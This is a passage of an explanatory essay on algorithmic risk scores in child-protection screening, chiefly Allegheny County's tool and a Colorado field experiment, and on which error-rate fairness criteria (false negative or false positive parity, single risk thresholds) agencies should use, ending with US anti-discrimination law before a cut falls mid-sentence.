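The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016, and Oregon later adapted it. For each child in a household reported to the hotline, the model estimates the risk that a court will remove the child from home within two years if the county investigates. It uses records from child welfare, courts, jails and other county services, but not race. The software turns the estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household.

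Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report that alleges abuse as the state defines it. Staff decide whether to investigate the others, which mostly allege neglect. If one of these other reports has a score above 17 and involves a child aged 16 or under, the screen shows a high-risk notice in place of the number. Investigation is then the default, and a supervisor has to approve any decision to close the report. The county later added a low-risk notice that recommends closing a report, but staff can disregard this notice without approval. The investigators who visit the family never see the score.

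Supervisors can override even the high-risk default. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that supervisors closed the reports of 21 per cent of the children the default covered. The team also observed and interviewed 13 screeners and supervisors in 2021. Staff told them that the score gave too little weight to the allegation in the current call and too much to a family's past contact with public services. One caseworker wanted to close a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody. Another recommended investigating a report with a score of 11 because it combined a drug allegation, young children, an earlier truancy case and worries about the children's teeth.

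Screening decisions also depend on who makes them. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that senior staff at a child abuse hotline were far more likely than newer colleagues to order an investigation at the same risk score, and that newer staff followed the score more closely. An agency's error rates can therefore change as experienced staff leave, even if the model stays the same.

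### The 2026 evaluation

The most detailed study of the tool's effects is *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026). Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose in the paper that they built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and have interests in a data analytics company.

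The researchers used 79,725 reports from January 2010 to September 2019, all of the kind that staff may close. They counted a report as Black if it named at least one Black child, and as white if it named a white child and no Black child. Both groups got the tool on the same day, so neither can serve as an untreated comparison. The study instead measures whether the tool affected them differently:

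change in gap = (Black rate after − Black rate before) − (white rate after − white rate before)

This isolates the tool's effect on the gap only if the two groups' rates would otherwise have moved in parallel.

Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated reports about Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports about white children. The gap then shrank by 3.3 points, mostly because staff investigated a smaller share of reports about Black children. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, the gap was 6.4 points and shrank by 3.1. It shrank most for scores of 18 to 20, falling by 6.0 points from 9.2. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute this to the high-risk default, which leaves staff less discretion. The gap also varied less from screener to screener.

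Reports about Black children had also been 3.7 percentage points more likely to lead to a child's removal within three months, and that gap fell by 1.9 points. As a check, the researchers used abuse reports as a comparison group, since the county investigates all of them with or without a score. That method gives a fall of 1.7 points, significant only at the 10 per cent level. The annual figures show that the overall gap in investigations dropped sharply in the year the tool arrived and then rebounded, while the drop among high-risk reports lasted.

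### The error table and its denominators

A smaller gap could mean that staff now miss more Black children in danger or needlessly investigate more white families. To rule this out, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted errors. A report is a false negative if staff closed it and the authorities removed a child within six months. A report is a false positive if staff investigated it and no removal followed within six months or, in a second version, if the investigation confirmed no allegation.

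| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed, child later removed | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, no removal | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, nothing confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every figure fell, though the evidence is weakest for missed removals among Black reports, where the p-value of 0.047 comes from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.09.

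The paper calls these figures false negative and false positive rates, but they appear to be shares of all reports. The county investigates all abuse reports, so their false positive rate must be 100 per cent, yet the paper puts it at 94 per cent for white and 89 per cent for Black reports before the tool was introduced. The figures can't be shares of investigated reports either. If 37 per cent of investigations were false positives, the other 63 per cent would have ended in a removal, but only about 9 per cent did within three months.

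Shares of all reports mix the error rate with the base rate:

share missed = base rate × FNR

share wrongly investigated = (1 − base rate) × FPR

A missed share of 1 or 2 per cent therefore sounds far better than the corresponding FNR. Over the whole period, staff had closed the reports in about a quarter of the cases that ended in removal within three months.

Even on the paper's own measure, errors fell without becoming more equal between Black and white reports. The missed share was 1.52 percentage points higher for Black reports before the tool and 1.53 points higher afterwards. The ratio between the two shares rose from about 2.0 to 2.3, because the missed share fell by 22 per cent for white reports and by 11 per cent for Black ones. An auditor who looked only at the gap in points or only at the ratio would not see that staff missed a smaller share in both groups.

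The paper doesn't publish the removal rates needed to convert its shares into an FNR and FPR, but its regression results allow rough estimates. The share of reports investigated minus the false positives gives the true positives, and adding the missed removals to the true positives gives the base rate.

| Rough estimates | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
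| Base rate (removal within six months) | 4% | 5% | 11% | 8% |
| FNR | 35% | 25% | 28% | 33% |
| FPR | 39% | 37% | 48% | 45% |

For white reports both error rates fell, which is an improvement in targeting. For Black reports the FPR fell but the FNR probably rose, which looks more like a higher threshold. An error of one point in a group's investigation rate would move these FNRs by 3 to 10 points, but some independent evidence supports the rise for Black reports. The paper's figures for 2015 to 2019 imply that removals within three months fell by about a fifth among Black reports, while missed removals fell by only 11 per cent. The claim that the tool improved decisions for both groups is therefore better supported for white children.

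Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated an "unwarranted disparity", a measure they take from research on foster care in Michigan. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) define it in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* as the racial gap in decisions among children with the same potential for future maltreatment. In the terms used here, with μ as the share of all children who would be maltreated if left at home:

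unwarranted disparity = (1 − μ) × FPR gap + μ × recall gap

In Allegheny County the total fell from between 8.8 and 10.4 points to between 6.2 and 7.2. But μ is small, so the total almost entirely reflects the FPR gap, and the table above shows that gap falling from about 9 points to about 8. Recall could therefore worsen considerably for one group and hardly change the total.

### Outcomes that depend on the decision

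All of these figures treat removal as the true outcome, but the county's decision affects whether a removal happens. If staff close a report, a removal usually follows only when someone reports the family again. A child who comes to harm without a second report counts as a true negative. If staff investigate and the family gets help that keeps the child safe at home, the case counts as a false positive. The data record each family's outcome only under the decision staff made, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

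The estimates for Black children are harder to interpret because staff investigated fewer reports about them after 2016, which left fewer occasions for a removal. If some of the earlier removals were unnecessary, the FNR could rise only because fewer such removals were being counted as true positives, even if no more children in danger went unnoticed. Rittenhouse and colleagues assume that the authorities remove only children who have been maltreated. They concede that this isn't always so, but argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often the assumption fails.

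Baron and colleagues partly avoid the problem in Michigan because chance largely determines which investigator handles a case. Some investigators leave nearly every child at home, so later outcomes in their cases approximate the risk among all children. Allegheny County doesn't appear to assign reports to screeners at random, which is why the evaluation there could give only a range.

Error rates can be calculated from observed outcomes or from the outcomes people would have had without the intervention. In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2020) argue that an agency deciding whom to help needs the second kind. They also prove that parity in observed error rates generally doesn't ensure parity in the rates without the intervention.

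Their example is a school that uses a model to choose pupils for tutoring. Everyone who gets a tutor passes the exam, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, 40 of each would fail without help, and the model correctly flags exactly those 80. If 30 of the flagged boys get a tutor, 90 boys pass, 30 of whom were flagged, so the boys' observed FPR is 33 per cent. The girls' is zero. The school could equalise the observed rates by no longer flagging the 30 boys who passed because of tutoring, or by flagging 20 girls who would pass without help, but either change would add errors to a model that had none.

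Observed equalised odds implies equalised odds without the intervention only if a balance condition holds. Simpler conditions would guarantee it, including equal base rates with and without the intervention, and an equal chance of treatment for people with the same prediction and the same untreated outcome. Coston and colleagues think these conditions are unlikely to hold in child welfare, where research suggests that race affects who gets an intervention even at the same level of risk. If they don't hold, the balance condition can be met only if its terms happen to cancel.

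They simulated 100,000 people in two groups with the same risk without treatment. Treatment cut the risk of a bad outcome by 90 per cent in both groups, but one group was much more likely to receive it. They then equalised the observed error rates with the method of Pleiss and colleagues, which averages errors over scores.

| | Treated more often | Treated less often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share treated | 71% | 40% |
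| Observed FNR, before → after correction | 58% → 63% | 56% → 63% |
| Untreated FNR, before → after | 50% → 58% | 50% → 64% |
| Untreated FPR, before → after | 33% → 30% | 33% → 34% |

The correction removed a 2-point gap in the observed false negative rate but created a 6-point gap in the untreated rate, which disadvantaged the group that already got less treatment.

To estimate untreated outcomes from real records, Coston and colleagues combine two models. One, s₀, is trained on closed reports and predicts the outcome without an investigation. The other, π, predicts how likely staff are to investigate. For each report, with Y as the observed outcome and T equal to 1 if staff investigated:

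estimated outcome = s₀ + [(1 − T)/(1 − π)] × (Y − s₀)

If staff investigated the report, the second term is zero and the estimate equals the prediction. If they closed it, the second term adds the prediction error, weighted more heavily when staff usually investigate similar reports, because each closed report then represents more of them. Recall without the intervention is the sum of these estimates over flagged reports, divided by the sum over all reports.

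They applied this to more than 30,000 calls in Allegheny County. They used a new report within six months as the outcome, because removal is observed only for families under investigation. A model trained in the ordinary way underestimated the risk of families whom an investigation had helped. If the county investigated half of all reports, that model would have identified just over half of the children later placed outside the home, compared with 73 per cent for a model trained on closed reports.

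The method works only if the records contain everything that affects both the staff's decision and the risk. It helps that the county's data include the type of allegation and the staff's own danger ratings, but the interviews by Cheng and colleagues suggest that staff also act on details of a call that may never be recorded. The harm from correcting the wrong rates has so far been shown only in simulation. Coston and colleagues did not try the correction on the Allegheny data because base rates and error rates there were already balanced by race.

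### What the score alone would have done

Cheng and colleagues asked instead what would have happened if the county had used no screeners and investigated every child with a score of 15 or more. After they had written the paper, the county sent them corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) re-ran the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

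| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff, with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The comparison is slightly biased against the score, because the hypothetical rule would investigate 59 per cent of these children and staff investigated 47 per cent. But the gap between Black and white children doesn't depend on that rule. The high-risk default alone applied to far fewer children, and it still covered 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children, a gap of nearly 12 points.

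In the original data, Cheng and colleagues found that recall, FPR and precision also mostly differed more by race under score-only rules than under the staff's decisions. The score alone appeared to be right for 51.0 per cent of children, and staff for 46.5 per cent. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the score and 50.4 per cent for staff, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. Selective labels would make such a comparison unreliable anyway, because wherever the score and the staff disagreed, the data show only what happened after the staff's decision.

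Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the exercise is "purely theoretical", since the county never meant the tool to work without people, and that the proper comparison is with what screeners did before. They are right about how to judge the county's policy, but the hypothetical rule still matters to an agency that is tempted to make its default harder to override.

The two studies' findings can both be true, even though one is that the score alone would widen the racial gap and the other is that the score's default narrowed it. At the same high score, staff used to investigate Black families more often than white ones, and a default that pushes the investigation rate for both groups towards 100% narrows that difference. But Black children get high scores more often, so following the score in every case would widen the gap across all reports.

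The size of the change is still disputed. In the table above, the staff's gap narrowed by less than 1 point, compared with 3.3 points in the 2026 evaluation. The critics' figures are for children and the evaluation's are for reports, and the critics' baseline begins in 2015, five years later than the evaluation's. According to a summary by Cheng and colleagues, an earlier study that the county commissioned, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019), found a smaller racial gap in investigations but possibly a larger one in accuracy. That fits the error table, which shows larger gains for white reports.

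### A field experiment in Colorado

Any before-and-after comparison may reflect something else that changed at the time. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, avoided this problem with a randomised experiment. From November 2020 to March 2022, teams of about five social workers in a large Colorado county could consult a similar 1-to-20 score for randomly chosen households. Vaithianathan and colleagues developed this tool too, and the experiment is part of a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead. The experiment covered 4,681 children. High scores triggered no default decision, and teams were free to ignore the score. They consulted it in at least 73 per cent of decisions.

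The main outcome was hospital visits, which child protection staff do not control. An investigation can still affect this outcome, but a child can be counted as harmed without anyone reporting the family again. Injury-related admissions were 21 per cent lower among children whose teams had the score (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of visit linked to maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Teams with the score investigated more of the children who later came to harm and fewer of those who did not, without investigating more families overall, as would be expected if both kinds of error had fallen.

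The results on race are much less certain, because only about 170 of the children were Black. Teams without the score investigated Black children with below-median risk 60 percentage points more often than other children at similar risk, while teams with the score investigated both groups at comparable rates. Some groups in this comparison contain as few as 23 children. Across all risk levels, the score reduced investigations of Black children by an estimated 13 percentage points, but this estimate is also imprecise.

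Grimon and Mills also estimate that the score reduced disparities in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by 50 to 80 per cent, but none of the reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint test, which they now attribute to an error in how a software command handled their variables.

Their simulations of a score-only rule match the critics' findings in Allegheny County: people with the score probably did better than the score alone would have, and they limited investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. But the racial gap shrank in different ways. In Allegheny County, the change came mainly among high-scoring reports, where the default applied. In Colorado, it came among Black children with low scores, and the chance of an investigation hardly rose with the score, with or without the tool.

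## Which error rate should be equal

Oregon tried to equalise both error rates, the team in Los Angeles equalised recall, and researchers studying Scotland's admission score argued against equalising errors at all. Which of them was right depends on what a flag does to the person who gets it and on what fairness between groups means, so the question has no purely mathematical answer.

### Help and punishment

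In *Case Study*, the Los Angeles team (Rodolfa, Higuera Mendieta and colleagues, 2020) justified its choice with a general rule based on whom a mistake harms. If a flag leads to punishment, such as a denial of bail or a longer sentence, mistakes harm the false positives, so an agency should compare FPRs. If a flag leads to help, mistakes harm the false negatives, who needed help and didn't get it, so the agency should compare FNRs.

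Under the rule, an agency can divide its false negatives by everyone in the group, by the people it didn't flag, or by the people with the outcome, which gives the FNR. Dividing by the people it didn't flag is useless in a small programme, because the result nearly reproduces each group's base rate. In Los Angeles, 4.42 per cent of all the people in the data had a new case, compared with 4.40 per cent of those left after the model picked its 150.

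The rule is attractive because it focuses on the people with the best grounds for complaint. It suits Los Angeles particularly well because prosecutors there use a service plan only if the person returns with a new case, so a plan for someone listed by mistake goes unused. Rodolfa and colleagues add that this use of the plans eases the usual worry about arrests as a biased measure of crime, because the unit needs to know who will return, whatever the reason.

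The same predictions could do harm if used for another purpose, as Rodolfa and colleagues acknowledge. If the police used the list to decide whom to watch, a false positive would put an innocent person under surveillance, and the FPR would become the rate to compare. Whether a model is assistive or punitive therefore depends on how people use its flags.

Some interventions both help and burden people. A child-welfare investigation can protect a child in danger, but it also burdens parents who have done nothing wrong. By this rule both error rates should be equal, which was Oregon's aim. But Oregon's score ranked Native American children less accurately than others, so new thresholds could equalise the FNRs or the FPRs but not both. The rule gives no reason to prefer either. Putting the child's safety first doesn't settle which to equalise, because a needless removal harms the child too.

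Unneeded help can also be a burden, and the error rates alone don't show how large that burden is. If 100 of the 1,000 members of Group D in Example 2 have the outcome, lowering the threshold to match Group C's FNR finds 34 more of them and wrongly flags another 307 people, about nine for every extra case. If half the group had the outcome, the same FNR and FPR would mean about one wrong flag per extra case. Nine unnecessary phone calls from a social worker may be justified if they keep one family housed, but nine unnecessary invasive tests per extra case may not be.

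Rodolfa and colleagues accept that agencies should often weigh several measures. Their rule works best where one kind of error is almost harmless, which isn't the case in child protection or cancer surveillance.

### One risk threshold for everyone

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel reject parity in either error rate and start from a single decision. Detaining a defendant before trial has a cost, c, whatever the defendant would have done. It prevents a crime, worth b, with a probability equal to the defendant's risk, r. Detention does more good than harm when:

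r ≥ c/b

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining a person does harm, the threshold for detention is a 50 per cent risk. A threshold of 25 per cent means that society is willing to detain four people to prevent one crime. The threshold does not depend on the defendant's group. An agency that uses a different threshold for some group will either detain people whose detention does more harm than good or release people whose detention would do more good than harm.

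Error rates differ between groups even when everyone faces the same threshold, because they depend on how risk is spread among people far from the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 25 per cent and everyone's risk is either 60 or 10 per cent.

| | Group J | Group K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People at 60% risk, all flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People at 10% risk, none flagged | 500 | 800 |
| FNR | 14% | 40% |
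| FPR | 31% | 10% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |

The agency treats any two people with the same risk the same way, yet the FPR is three times as high in Group J as in Group K. To raise Group K's FPR to 31 per cent, the agency would have to flag about 185 Group K members who are at 10 per cent risk, which would benefit nobody in Group J. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Equal treatment depends on how the agency decides cases at the margin, but error rates also include people far from it.

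A policy that hurts a group can even improve the group's FPR. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start enforcing minor drug laws, mostly against Black people, and that judges release these new defendants because they pose little risk of violence. If judges had been detaining 160 of the 800 Black defendants who would not have gone on to commit a violent crime, the FPR would have been 20 per cent. Adding 400 nonviolent defendants, all released, would lower it to 13 per cent.

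They also used the Broward County data to test what happens when they deliberately worsened their own risk estimates for Black defendants. They merged low-risk and high-risk people into larger and larger groups and gave everyone in a group its average risk, while keeping the threshold at 25 per cent. As the estimates bunched around the average, fewer Black defendants exceeded the threshold, and their FPR fell. When it matched the white FPR, the AUC had dropped from 0.76 to 0.57.

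The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defendant who goes on to commit a violent crime has a higher score than a randomly chosen defendant who does not. At 0.76 the model ranks about three in four such pairs correctly, and at 0.57 it does little better than chance. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe the Black defendants the model still flags as "simply unlucky".

The example is a good argument against checking the FPR alone. The merging lowered the FPR because the average risk among Black defendants, 21 per cent, was below the threshold. With a threshold of 15 per cent, the same merging would have put more people above the threshold and raised the FPR. An auditor who also compared FNRs would almost certainly catch the trick, since a score that ranks people so badly misses many more of those with the outcome at any given FPR.

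A single threshold also has a weakness when the agency knows much less about one group. Suppose two groups each have a base rate of 20 per cent, and the agency has detailed records on the first group and none on the second. It can then do no better than give everyone in the second group a risk of 20 per cent. These scores are calibrated, but with a cut-off of 25 per cent for both groups, nobody in the second group is flagged. If a flag brings help, the programme misses everyone in that group who needs it, and the group's FNR is 100 per cent.

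Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that a lender can discriminate even with calibrated scores and a uniform threshold. They describe a bank that wants to turn away Black applicants, so it scores people only on their postcode and ignores income and credit history. They conclude that an agency has to use all the relevant information it has, which is sound advice but doesn't help people whose information nobody collected.

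They also list cases where a single threshold may be wrong. Detention might do more social damage in one group than in another, places might be scarce, or a decision might affect many people besides the person scored. Places are normally scarce in the programmes described in the earlier sections, so the second exception is a large concession where those programmes are concerned.

Rodolfa and colleagues also reply that few people object when an agency picks a fairer but slightly less accurate model, even though someone who would have received help under the more accurate model then gets none. Group-specific thresholds, they argue, make the same trade-off more visibly. The reply is fair, but it shows that both practices need a justification, and a critic could reject both.

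### Error gaps as evidence of unfairness

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, law professor Hellman (2020) defends attention to error rates by separating what an official should believe from what the official should do. Equal precision helps with belief, because a flag is then equally likely to be correct for each group. What to do also depends on how harmful a mistake would be. In one of her examples, a family finds a bat in the house, and the doctor thinks a bite very unlikely but recommends rabies shots for the baby because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75 per cent sure that a man threw a punch should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one.

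An official's tolerance for each kind of error reflects how harmful they judge that error to be, and Hellman argues that this judgement should be the same for every group. She measures it by dividing the false positive rate by the false negative rate. In the COMPAS data, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants, as though detaining a harmless person mattered less when that person is Black.

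Hellman accepts that an unequal ratio of errors can mislead, for the reason Corbett-Davies and Goel give. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, the ratio of errors would differ from the ratio among strong suspects, even if the standard of proof were the same. She therefore treats an unequal ratio as grounds for suspicion. The agency should then put more effort into checking that its data are accurate, and ask where any real difference in risk came from.

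Hellman describes a parole board that learns that prisoners who were abused as children reoffend more often. If the board therefore keeps them in prison longer, its predictions may be correct, but it uses one injustice as the reason for a further harm. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. The argument is much weaker when a flag brings help, because extra support for people put at risk by an earlier wrong helps repair that wrong. She agrees that more false positives among Black people would matter less if a high score led to services instead of prison.

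The ratio of FPR to FNR can be the same in two groups even when their error rates differ greatly. If one group has an FNR of 20 per cent and an FPR of 10 per cent, and another has rates of 60 and 30 per cent, the ratio is 0.5 in both, although both error rates are three times as high in the second group. An agency that uses this ratio should therefore compare the rates too. Once an agency has equalised the FNRs, the ratios can be equal only if the FPRs are also equal, so the remaining FPR gap still needs an explanation under this standard.

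Hellman also answers an argument against a more lenient threshold for Black defendants. Most victims of violent crime know their attacker, the argument goes, so detaining dangerous Black defendants mainly protects other Black people, and a lenient threshold may harm the community it was meant to help. She replies with the example of an exam that wrongly gives many well-prepared men poor grades. Unprepared men who never took the exam then face less competition for jobs, but that doesn't make the exam fair to the men who took it. Her reply works for fairness among the people scored, but a public agency still has to consider victims when it decides how many people to detain.

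Hedden (2021) presents the sharpest case against requiring equal error rates in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. Suppose everyone gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms, and the coins land heads in exact proportion to their labels. The predictor reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. It would be hard to design a fairer predictor, and no other method could predict better.

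| | First room | Second room |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coins and their chance of heads | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The error rates differ because the second room has more coins that are hard to predict. The impossibility theorems don't explain the difference, since the base rates are equal. Hedden examines eleven criteria and rules out all but calibration as necessary for fairness. In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) also argues against equal FPRs as a measure of fairness, partly because equalising them requires different thresholds for different groups.

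Equalising the FNRs in this example would also raise the second room's FPR from 40 to 85 per cent, because the predictor would have to call heads for three quarters of the coins labelled 40 per cent to cut the FNR there to 10 per cent. The second room starts with higher rates of both errors, as Hispanic patients did in the cancer study, so the FPR gap would grow from 10 points to 55.

"People are not coins", in its summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, agrees that error-rate criteria are not necessary for fairness in every system, but holds that Hedden's argument doesn't apply to most automated systems in use today. One important difference is that a coin's label gives the chance for that particular coin, whereas a risk score is an average over people with similar records. Ten people with a score of 60 per cent might include six who are certain to have the outcome and four who are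 certain not to, and the agency could tell them apart with better records. In that case, a high error rate in their group reflects the agency's ignorance, which it could reduce.

Hedden grants that the rooms in his example lack the history that race and sex have, and that violating a criterion can be some evidence of unfairness. His argument is about predictions, not what an agency does with them, and he lists different risk thresholds for different groups among the possible remedies for an unjust result. So an agency can agree with Hedden that its model is fair and still have reason to equalise the FNRs of its programme.

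### Weighing the errors and tolerating a gap

Exact parity is rarely worth its full price. In *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025) propose minimising the total cost of errors while keeping the groups' FNRs within a small distance of each other. With α as the cost of a false negative and β as the cost of a false positive, the agency minimises:

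sum over groups of (α × FNR + β × FPR) × group's share of the population

They suggest a tolerance such as 5 per cent, but their example applies it to the predicted rate of reoffending, which is closer to demographic parity than to FNR parity.

Groups C and D show the benefit of allowing a tolerance. Suppose the groups are the same size, half of each group has the outcome, and false negatives and false positives are equally harmful.

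| Largest FNR gap allowed | FNR, Group C | FNR, Group D | FPR gap | Errors per 1,000 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 15.9% | 30.9% | 15 points | 234 |
| 5 points | 19.1% | 24.1% | 25 points | 236 |
| None | 21.4% | 21.4% | 30 points | 240 |

The 5-point tolerance achieves two thirds of the reduction in the FNR gap with less than half of the extra errors. But it doesn't limit the FPR gap, which still grows by 10 points.

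Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023) limit that gap in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*. They start from an extreme case in which everyone in one group has a 51 per cent chance of reoffending and everyone in another has 49 per cent. A threshold of 50 per cent gives FPRs of 100 per cent and zero. A strict defender of one threshold would accept this, but a 2-point difference in risk seems a poor excuse for a 100-point difference in treatment. If the risks were 99 and 1 per cent, the same gap would look reasonable. They therefore allow the group with the higher base rate a higher FPR, up to a limit:

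FPR gap ≤ λ × gap in base rates

λ = (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative) / cost of inequality

The cost of inequality is a penalty for the imbalance itself, added to the harm from each error. If λ is zero, the FPRs must be equal. If λ is very large, almost any difference in base rates is enough to permit any gap in FPRs. The 51 and 49 per cent case passes only if λ is at least 50. Base rates are a stand-in here, since the criterion strictly compares the average risk of people without the outcome in each group.

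In Broward County the FPR gap was 21 points and the base rates were 12 points apart, so the gap passes if λ is at least about 1.8. If both errors are equally bad, λ reaches that level only when inequality is given no more than about 1.1 times the weight of a false positive. If a false negative is 15 times as bad as a false positive, which is near the top of the range Chouldechova cites, the limit rises to about 9 times the weight of a false positive. The worse an agency considers a missed offender, the larger the disparity it may impose under this formula on people who would not have offended. Many of those people would find that hard to accept.

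The answer therefore depends on who decides how much each kind of error matters. Menghani and colleagues let the user set λ and offer guidance on eliciting the user's preferences. Wu and colleagues admit that the balance is "inherently vague and tough" in criminal justice, where a missed offender endangers the public and needless prosecution stigmatises communities. The user will usually be the agency, which has its own interests. A child-welfare department that fears headlines about a child's death may give little weight to the harm of needless visits to other families.

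In Los Angeles, the data scientists and the City Attorney's policymakers settled the question in a series of conversations. Rodolfa and colleagues describe the decision as a choice of policy and judgement. An elected body would have a better claim to decide how to weigh the errors of a punitive programme. Whoever sets the weights should publish them before seeing the results by group, because otherwise they could easily choose λ to excuse whatever gap they find.

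People who agree on how harmful each error is must still decide which groups to compare. Wu and colleagues note that a survey might list six religions, seven races and 20 countries of origin, or 840 combinations. Menghani and colleagues wrote a procedure that searches such combinations for the one that most clearly exceeds the limit, then tests whether the excess could be due to chance. This is better than checking a short list of groups chosen in advance, though a subgroup of a few dozen people can have a large disparity that no test will detect.

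### When the people at highest risk gain least

On all of these views, the programme ought to reach people with the outcome, but this makes sense only if reaching them helps. Phone calls and budgeting advice may keep a family with modest debts in its home but do nothing for a family that faces eviction next week.

FNR parity can then hide a large inequality. In this invented example, a case is preventable if the programme would stop the outcome.

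| | Group L | Group M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who will have the outcome without help | 200 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | 100 |
| FNR | 50% | 50% |
| Preventable cases | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 50 | 10 |
| Preventable cases missed | 50% | 90% |

In Group M, the people with the highest scores have problems that the programme can't solve, and the people it could help have lower scores. An auditor would find equal false negative rates in the two groups, even though the programme prevents five times as many cases in Group L as in Group M.

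FNR parity gives the right answer if the programme prevents the same share of cases among flagged and unflagged people in each group. Rodolfa and colleagues assumed that their programme would work equally well for everyone, and they say the city needs to check this. They also assumed that the extra attention from prosecutors would benefit people, and they call for a review of the project's ethics if it doesn't.

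Unequal benefit is a problem for a single risk threshold too. If a programme prevents only a share e of the cases it reaches, the formula for the threshold becomes:

r ≥ c/(e × b)

Suppose c/b is 5 per cent. The risk cut-off should then be 10 per cent for a group in which the programme prevents half of all cases, and 20 per cent for a group in which it prevents a quarter. The argument for treating equal risks equally therefore becomes one for treating equal benefits equally, which can require different risk cut-offs for different groups.

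Ranking people by benefit can also go wrong when a programme works badly for a group because nobody designed it with that group in mind. In the tutoring example of Coston and colleagues, girls gained nothing because the sessions clashed with their sports practice. Ranking by benefit would send every tutor to the boys, when the school should reschedule the sessions instead.

Benefit is also hard to measure. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without help, so an agency can't count preventable cases in its records the way it counts false negatives. It needs an experiment or strong assumptions to estimate them. Grimon and Mills's experiment in Colorado randomized whether workers saw the risk score, but not which families were investigated, so it can't show which families an investigation helps.

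The homelessness unit in Los Angeles County, described earlier, picks people from its list at random, so those it doesn't pick can serve as a comparison. By following both sets of people, the county could estimate at little cost how much the programme helps each demographic group. It would need to follow a large number of people, though, because most of those picked never enrol.

### The law on group-specific thresholds in the United States

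American law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which someone treats people differently because of a trait such as race, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule harms one group more without sufficient justification. Setting a different threshold for each race may be disparate treatment, while unequal error rates under a single threshold could at most be disparate impact.

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds public agencies, and courts are suspicious of any racial classification an agency uses. Hellman concludes that an agency may not set a different cut-off for each race, but she thinks it may use race to decide which other facts a model should count. For instance, unstable housing might predict rearrest among white defendants but not among Black defendants, and a model could then count it only for white defendants.

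Adding race to a model can have much the same numerical effect as lowering one group's cut-off, as it did in the cancer study. A court might still treat the two differently, because only the lower cut-off openly applies a separate standard.

Courts have been more permissive about the use of sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a single score cut-off flagged women at a lower risk than men. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court approved the use of sex in a risk tool because it made the tool more accurate. That reasoning supports separate score cut-offs that represent the same risk, but not the cut-offs at different risks that FNR parity usually needs.

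In this context, scholars argue most about *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of their racial pattern. Rodolfa and colleagues report that some scholars read the ruling as a possible bar on adjusting a model's output by race. Others think the city erred by taking back something people had already earned, in which case an agency could still change its thresholds for future decisions. That debate predates the Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina, which made it harder for an agency to defend setting thresholds by race.

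Disparate impact gives agencies a reason to look for disparities, but the usual test compares selection rates, not error rates. Under this "four-fifths rule", a practice is suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of another's. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* points out that the test isn't a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it can miss harmful practices and flag harmless ones. In Example 1, both error rates were equal after the agency matched the FNRs, but it flagged 336 people per 1,000 in Group B and 445 in Group A. The ratio is 76 per cent, so a programme that satisfied equalised odds exactly would fail the test.

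Federal enforcement of disparate impact has since shrunk sharply. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that opposed disparate-impact rules and asked agencies not to enforce them, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Education Department removes key rules against discrimination*. Several departments then changed their regulations:

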